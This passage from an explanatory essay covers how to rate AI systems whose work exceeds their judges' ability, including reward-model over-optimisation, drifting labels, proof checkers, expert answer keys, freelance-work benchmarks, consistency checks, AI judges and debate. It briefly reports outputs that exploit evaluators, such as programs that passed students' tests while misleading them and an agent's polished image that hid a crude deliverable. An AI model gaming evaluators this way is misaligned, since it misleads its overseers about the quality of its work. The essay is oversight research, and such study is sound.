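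The logarithm also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. With a penalty strength of 1, raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's relative probability by 10 under raw scores, but only by about 1.01 under the transformed ones. In the experiments, training on transformed scores gave larger improvements for the same amount of change in the language model, according to evaluator models not used in training.

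A reference fixes the zero point within a prompt, but scores are comparable across prompts only if all the references are equally good. Two engine lists would have the same problem if each fixed a different local engine at 2800. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by subtracting the average score of twelve generated reference responses for each prompt. The order of responses within each prompt stayed the same, but the responses selected as the top 30% of the pooled HelpSteer set were rated 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than without the subtraction, across all six reward models. The subtraction had removed real differences in quality between prompts, so 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers.

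Absolute ratings can supply the missing information. In another experiment, the researchers trained reward models on groups of four rated responses. One term of the loss compared score differences with rating differences within each group, and another compared the group's average score with its average rating. Including the second term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points in the larger of two models, but slightly reduced the share of response pairs ranked correctly within a prompt, from 76.1% to 75.3%. The model that was worse at filtering data would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark of pairwise accuracy.

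Ratings of this kind fix both the zero point and the unit, provided that raters use the scale the same way for every prompt. References do not change the unit of the score gaps. With either method, the judges' preferences still determine which answer scores higher, so a reference that they wrongly prefer to a better answer will still get the higher score.

### Keeping old comparisons and adding new ones

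Engine rating lists link generations by keeping old results and having new engines play frozen old ones. Reward models can use both methods, although developers often use only the first. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each with new comparisons from the latest language model. They again used a large reward model in place of human judges. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Training the language model too far drove its true score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive under every way of combining the comparisons.

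Each pair in that experiment came from a single generation, so no comparison linked an old response with a new one. The older data helped only because the network generalised from it. Anthropic's interface in 2022 could show responses from two different models side by side, and the researchers often had several versions running at once. Such comparisons show how much better the new responses are for the same prompt. They give the two generations' scores a common zero point on that prompt, but not across prompts.

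*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses older outputs for a different purpose, to reduce forgetting in a reward model. The method trains a student model to imitate a teacher, with a reward model that learns to tell their responses apart. If the reward model trains only on the student's latest responses, it can stop detecting earlier faults, and the student can return to them. Including some old comparisons in each update reduces this problem, but it doesn't place the student's generations on one scale, because the teacher's response always counts as the winner.

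Old comparisons are useful only if the criterion for winning has stayed the same. It stayed the same in Wolf and colleagues' experiment because one fixed model supplied all the labels. Human preferences can change, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that accounts for this by giving older comparisons exponentially less weight. When old and new labels disagree, a developer therefore needs to know whether the responses or the judges have changed. Showing some of the old pairs to the current judges would help determine which.

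New labels on the latest responses correct the unit where it matters most. Suppose a score gap of 1 used to predict a 73% preference, but for new responses with that gap, judges prefer the higher-scoring one only 60% of the time. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41, so multiplying the scores by 0.41 would restore the unit on average. Retraining on the new labels can also correct the order of the responses, which rescaling can't do.

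Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for repeated relabelling. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern, with most methods gaining little after the third round and some over-optimisation remaining after the fourth. They got the most reliable results by restarting from the original language model each round. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

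Anthropic's researchers tested the same idea with human judges, using reward models updated roughly once a week. They trained one language model with 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of the project and another with the same number drawn from early and later stages. People clearly preferred the second model's responses, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more data. The final reward model was still less accurate on later responses, agreeing with people on 74% of the earliest comparisons, 70% of the intermediate ones and 67% of the latest.

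Developers can use fewer labels by concentrating them on the highest-scoring responses, where Zhang and colleagues' argument implies that errors do the most harm. If they instead use better responses from a stronger model, the reward model may learn that model's superficial habits. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare excellent responses and write explicit grading criteria from the differences. On health questions, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% with the initial criteria to 34.4% with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the wins, but the trained model's score on HealthBench, a test with criteria from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

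### Ensembles and penalties

An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, and developers can treat disagreement among them as a sign that a response is unlike the training data. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with small reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. Larger reward models benefited more from averaging, and their results came close to those from keeping all the comparisons.

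An ensemble of reward models doesn't determine the zero point. Using the lowest score in the ensemble requires first aligning the models' constants for each prompt, perhaps with a shared reference response. Averaging the scores gives a steadier unit than a single model does, but only new labels can show whether that unit is right for new responses. An ensemble also doesn't change which criterion wins. Models trained on the same judgements tend to agree on the judges' mistakes, so low disagreement between them can be falsely reassuring.

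The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps responses closer to those the reward model was trained on, but it fixes none of the three. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early and didn't improve the score at a given distance from the starting model. *Controllable AI* likewise concludes that such a penalty limits drift but can't correct an outdated reward.

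### When the labels are wrong

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues, every new label was correct by definition because the gold model defined the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out a separate error, in which human judges choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses with broken web links. The crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. Training the reward model on the same people's judgments of newer responses would update it to match their preferences, including their mistaken preference for responses with broken links.

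As with votes on a leaderboard, a good fit to the labels wouldn't reveal this. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows the same for judges' habitual preferences, such as one for familiar formats. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how such a bias continues from the labels into the score gaps and then into the trained model. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the formula for ideal training gives

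$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}\; e^{\,(r_B - r_A)/\lambda}$$

In the earlier example of a weak judge, A was 200 Elo points better than B, but B's style gave it an apparent lead of 30 points. That lead is a score gap of 0.17. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1, the trained model gives the worse response 85% of the time. With half the penalty, it does so 97% of the time. On a leaderboard, the same error would have given B 54% of the votes.

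Reference responses don't change this result, because they lower both scores equally. Old comparisons and ensembles don't change it either if the same judges supplied the labels, and more labels from those judges only make the estimate of the 0.17 gap more precise. Correcting the result requires labels with a better winning criterion, and a few may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the late collapse. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gets such labels by carrying out the research proposals that its reward model rates highest and recording the results.

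## What can replace the judgement of weaker humans

A few correct labels can improve a reward model or test a panel of voters if they come from a source more reliable than the judges. The best source is a task where a rule determines the outcome, as in chess. Without such a rule, testers can compare a system with finished human work or with models of known capability, look for contradictions in its answers, or have other AI systems help the judges.

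### Outcomes decided by rule

A person doesn't need to understand how a system achieved a result to record whether a program passes its tests, whether an event happens by a given date, or whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones.

Proof checkers come closest to a chess referee. In the programming language Lean, mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs are all code, and a small program called the kernel checks each proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that passing this check establishes the proof's formal statement, without anyone having to read the proof.

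On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Claimed proofs appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean but no paper, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers within a day. The Lean community then announced its "full confidence" in the result (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

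Lean's kernel settled whether the proof established the formal statement. People still had to check that the proof used only the standard axioms, since an extra axiom could assume the result. They also ran several independently written checkers in case the kernel had a fault. Finally, the formal statement had to express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contained a definition written years earlier, and two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched it.

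A less famous theorem may have no such definition, and mistakes in translation are easy to make. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, for example, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean, and the kernel will accept a proof of the altered version. A theorem can also have conditions that no number satisfies, so that it is true but never applies.

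*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a partial safeguard in which one language model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical English and another compares the translation with the original conjecture. This check relies on fallible AI judges. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a slower check for a theorem from quantum complexity theory. One of the original paper's authors and the project team read the main statement and every definition beneath it, down to Lean's most basic terms. This still requires human judgement, but of a few definitions instead of millions of lines.

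Fukui's experience suggests that someone who could not referee a proof can still use a proof checker. Fukui, a psychiatrist rather than a mathematician, had submitted a proof about magic squares to a journal. A reviewer doubted the proof without finding an error and recommended checking it in Lean. Translating the last step into Lean with AI coding agents forced Fukui to state one claim separately, which revealed that the manuscript had never proved it.

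A checker can't measure how much better one successful system is than another. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewrite proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. The kernel accepts both, so they tie. A mathematician who wants to understand the argument would probably prefer the shorter proof, but using that preference to rank the systems would again rely on human judgement.

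Most research has no formal statement to check, so testers often compare a system's final answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists and turned formulas into numerical answers that are hard to guess. Most of the calculations would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right.

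Astra at first seemed to have missed several more. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case. The experts could settle these disagreements because they could still follow the calculations. If they couldn't, a mismatch would show only that at least one of the two answers was wrong. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can also raise a score but never lower it. However, the answers marked right are probably correct, because two independent derivations that reach the same unguessable number are unlikely to share a mistake.

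The test was too easy to separate the best agents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and Astra solved the same 46 plus three more. If the two agents were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the same agent solved all three problems on which they differed. Chandra and colleagues also stress that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen the theory and the question. In their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems.

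Errors in answer keys are common elsewhere too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by a leading model on six physics benchmarks. Only 19 were the model's. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same number. On four of the benchmarks, the audit covered only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, which are more likely to be faulty, so the 94% share of false errors doesn't apply to benchmark questions in general. But the audit does show that scores near the top of a benchmark may depend more on the answer key than on the models.

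Software tests have the same weakness, because they check only the cases somebody thought of. This is how programs that misled student evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could pass every test the students wrote. Ansari and colleagues mention that audits found further defects in software benchmarks that experts had already revised.

Forecasts need no answer key, because events supply it. If a system gives an event the probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the usual Brier score is

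$$(p - o)^2$$

with lower scores being better. The score has a fixed zero, which is perfect foresight, and it rewards honest probabilities. It takes many questions to separate good forecasters, though. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22. The difference reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance only after about 320 independent questions, and for long-range forecasts the results arrive years later.

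### Human work as a fixed competitor

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, put human work back into the comparison. They collected 240 finished freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analyses, along with each client's brief and files. An AI agent receives the same materials. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The agent succeeds on a project if most evaluators say yes, and its automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

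The best agent of October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The professionals' files never change, so they can't drift, but the agents' working conditions changed. By mid-2026 agents had better software, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised drafts. Some of the early rise may therefore have come from these improvements rather than from the models.

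The index also publishes Elo ratings with the human professionals fixed at 1000. This gives the scale the human anchor that engine lists lost, but each project has its own professional, so 1000 doesn't represent one level of skill. The first agents were also very far below the anchor. Manus succeeded on six projects, a score of 2.5% if ties count as wins. By the usual formula, that puts it 636 points below the humans, and a seventh success would have reduced the gap to 609. Its published rating was 509, only 491 points below the humans, which would predict a score of 5.6%. The published ratings also use comparisons between agents, and evidently a single scale didn't fit both kinds of result.

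People still have to judge because a finished file isn't a finished job. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety later built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers set its threshold so that it matched human verdicts on four earlier agents, which had succeeded on 3.3% of projects. They then tried it on two new models:

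| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. To discover this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents still do badly.

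The human evaluators also have limits. They spent an average of about 11 minutes judging work that had taken professionals an average of 29 hours. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliably people judge an agent that succeeds on 40% of projects, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

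The comparison will stop separating agents as they approach 100%. Because a tie counts as success, an agent that exactly matched the professional on every project would score 100%, and a far better agent could score no higher. Even before that point, the same gain in rating produces a smaller increase in the success rate. An improvement of 100 rating points raises the success rate from 50% to 64%, which is about 34 more projects. Starting from 97%, the same improvement adds only three projects, and the evaluators' mistakes could easily hide it.

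Comparisons between agents can continue beyond that point, and Mazeika and colleagues designed their ratings so that agents can pass 1000. But when both agents have completed a project successfully, the evaluators choose the one whose work is better overall. The index then becomes a preference leaderboard, with all the difficulties of relying on judges who could not have done the work themselves.

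### Reference models of known capability

Testers can also measure a new model against older ones, much as engine lists use frozen engines. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is about whether this still works once all the models solve every task on a benchmark. The models then have identical scores but may solve the tasks in different ways. The study tests whether a full transcript of a correct solution, including the model's reasoning and tool use, can predict how the model will do on harder tasks.

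The researchers simulated the problem with past releases. They divided models into half-year periods and used each period's models as references for the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The prediction methods saw only correct solutions to saturated tasks, so a model's score could give nothing away. The harder tasks served to measure each model's true capability, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with capability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

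$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the task as the opponent. Each task's difficulty stayed fixed across periods, which kept capabilities from different periods on one scale.

The main experiment covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, with seven or eight reference models in each period. The baseline assigned every new model the average capability of the reference models. Two other methods used measurable features of the text, such as its length, or a numerical summary of its content. An AI judge either scored transcripts one at a time or compared a new model's transcript with a reference model's. The researchers then used the reference models' known capabilities to convert these signals into predictions. The mean squared errors were:

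| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Maths | Science | All four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Numerical summary | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Scoring one at a time | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had a squared error 5.3 times smaller than the baseline's, so the typical miss fell from about 1.2 units of capability to 0.5. It had the lowest error in every field, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline was also easy to beat. New models are usually stronger than old ones, so a baseline that added the typical half-year gain would probably have done better.

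The useful information was spread throughout the transcripts. In maths and coding, removing any one third of each transcript made no significant difference. Removing the model's reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Companies often hide this reasoning, but even without it, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models that the researchers tested on coding. Its errors didn't grow when new models were far stronger than the references.

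The judge failed on the first large group of reasoning models, which companies released in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before answering. With reference models from late 2024, the error in maths was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated every reasoning model by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest version of the formula, that understates a model's odds of solving a task by a factor of 8 to 20. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the length of the transcripts was not the whole problem.

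These predictions assume that good work will continue to look as it did in the reference models. The researchers noticed the 2025 failure only because they had harder tasks with known answers. A tester who had run out of such tasks would have seen confident estimates and no sign that the estimates were far too low.

### Contradictions in a system's answers

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may notice that two answers can't both be right. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this idea to look for mistakes in superhuman systems. They gave the chess engine Leela Chess Zero pairs of positions that should have the same value. For example, a position's value doesn't change when the colours and the side to move are both swapped, or when the board is rotated in an ending without pawns. If a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after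 it.

Suppose an engine estimates the expected score at $v_1$ for a position and $v_2$ for its mirror image. Whatever the true value $t$ is,

$$\max\big(|v_1 - t|,\, |v_2 - t|\big) \ge \frac{|v_1 - v_2|}{2}$$

If two estimates of the same value are 0.9 and 0.5, at least one is wrong by 0.2 or more. A beginner can establish this without understanding the position.

Leela plays chess far better than any person, but the researchers found pairs of equivalent boards that it evaluated in opposite ways. They found similar faults outside chess. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse over the years, which is impossible for a record. An AI model deciding bail in invented legal cases granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

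In 2024, Paleka and a larger group turned the method into a score for forecasters. If a system gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays one dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the system loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. The size of such guaranteed losses measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. Systems with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions were resolved, so the score gives some indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known.

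That relationship may not survive if developers train systems to be consistent. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about whether an event will or won't happen, but its forecasts are useless. An engine that makes the same mistake on a board and on its mirror image also passes a check that compares the two. Contradictions therefore show the minimum amount of error in a system, but not the maximum. The number of contradictions also depends on which pairs the tester tries, so it can't set a zero point or a unit for ratings. Consistency checks are most useful for rejecting a system, or a judge, that would otherwise appear reliable.

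### AI judges, critiques and debate

AI judges can read far more than people can, but they need an outside check as much as human voters do. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers. AI judges then rated the hypotheses with the same instructions and scale. No AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, such as novelty or the probability of being true. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

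The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped. One AI judge also gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20, but the scientists' ratings didn't support that preference.

AI judges did somewhat better when they compared two hypotheses directly, agreeing with the scientists 53 to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way. Failing this consistency check would have cast doubt on the judges even without the scientists' ratings. The judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

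More encouragingly, Bao and colleagues found in the same study that a fairly small reward model trained on the scientists' preferences outperformed the best AI judges by up to 27%. It also matched the scientists more closely than reviewers matched one another. An AI judge can evidently learn expert opinion from enough examples. However, the scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and nobody had tested whether the hypotheses were true. The reward model is therefore anchored to what experts like, which may differ from what is correct.

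AI systems can also help people judge instead of replacing them. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of computer code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained errors a language model had made naturally. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. People working with the model invented fewer bugs than the model alone and found about as many real ones. A critique is easier to trust than a bare verdict because it often gives the judge something to test, such as an input on which the program fails.

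Debate applies the same idea with two opposing systems. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for different answers to a question about a long story that the judge could not read. The models could quote passages, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

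Debate made the human judges' ratings more sensitive to correctness. Suppose one system always gives the correct answer and another always gives the wrong one. Judges who are right 60% of the time would put the first system 70 points ahead, and judges who are right 88% of the time would put it 346 points ahead. Both figures are too low, but a difference in style is much less likely to hide a 346-point lead.

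Debate's advantage may depend on the kind of task. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of questions. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Where the judge already had the same information, as in maths problems, the results were mixed. Tasks with a hidden text favour debate because a short quotation can settle the dispute. A long proof or a business plan may contain an error that neither debater can reduce to a point the judge can check.

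Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and questions with known answers, which researchers needed to count the judges' mistakes. To measure whether debate between much stronger systems still favours the truth, researchers need an independent way to establish what is true. The close link between solving a problem and judging it suggests that the benefit of debate could shrink as problems exceed the judge's ability.

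### What each substitute fixes

The substitutes differ in which parts of a rating scale they hold in place:

| Substitute | What decides who won | Zero point and unit | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes decided by rule | The rule, if the tests or formal statement are right | Set by the choice of tasks | Code, formal mathematics, forecasts |
| Fixed human work | Human evaluators | Set by the professionals' work until success nears 100% | Commissioned work with a finished example |
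| Reference models | Known answers to harder tasks | Set by older models while new ones resemble them | Benchmarks with full transcripts |
| Consistency checks | Logic, which can reveal errors but not correctness | None | Linked questions and equivalent positions |
| AI judges, critiques and debate | The verdict of a judge, with or without AI help | Borrowed from cases with known answers | Tasks that resemble those cases |

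Only the first substitute removes the judge from each comparison, and people still have to choose the tests or approve the statement. Few tasks have a standard as firm as the perfect play that anchors ratings in Connect Four. A rule that covers only part of a task is still worth using for that part. For example, a research report may contain a calculation that a program can check, even if the report's importance remains a matter of opinion.

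Testers can use checkable tasks to measure how far to trust human judges on tasks that can't be checked. Suppose system A leads system B by 200 rating points when a rule decides the winner, but by only 50 when people vote on the same answers without knowing the outcome. If neither system has an advantage in style, the voters' sensitivity is one quarter. If the same voters then prefer A by 30 points on tasks that can't be checked, the best estimate of its true lead there is 120 points.

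That estimate assumes that voters are equally sensitive on checkable tasks and on tasks with no known answer, which no one can test. The evidence so far is discouraging for estimates of absolute performance but better for rankings. The AI judge of freelance work ranked new models well but overstated their success by a factor of two to three, and the judge of transcripts underestimated an entire class of new models. Testers can at least vary the difficulty of the checkable tasks. If sensitivity falls steadily as these tasks get harder, testers should assume that it is lower still on harder tasks with no known answer.

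Some tasks have no outcome to check beyond people's preferences. A joke is good if its audience laughs, whether or not they could write a better one. Other tasks seem uncheckable only because their results come late. An experiment can eventually test a scientific hypothesis, and a company can record whether an AI system's sales forecast was right.

Human judgement is hard to replace when more than preference is at stake but no clear result ever arrives. A government that follows an AI system's advice on education will see what happens, but not what would have happened under a rival system's advice. Critics can find factual errors and contradictions in both proposals, and a debate may reveal the main disagreements. If neither proposal is ruled out, people must still choose between them, and a rating based on such choices measures how often a system persuaded people.
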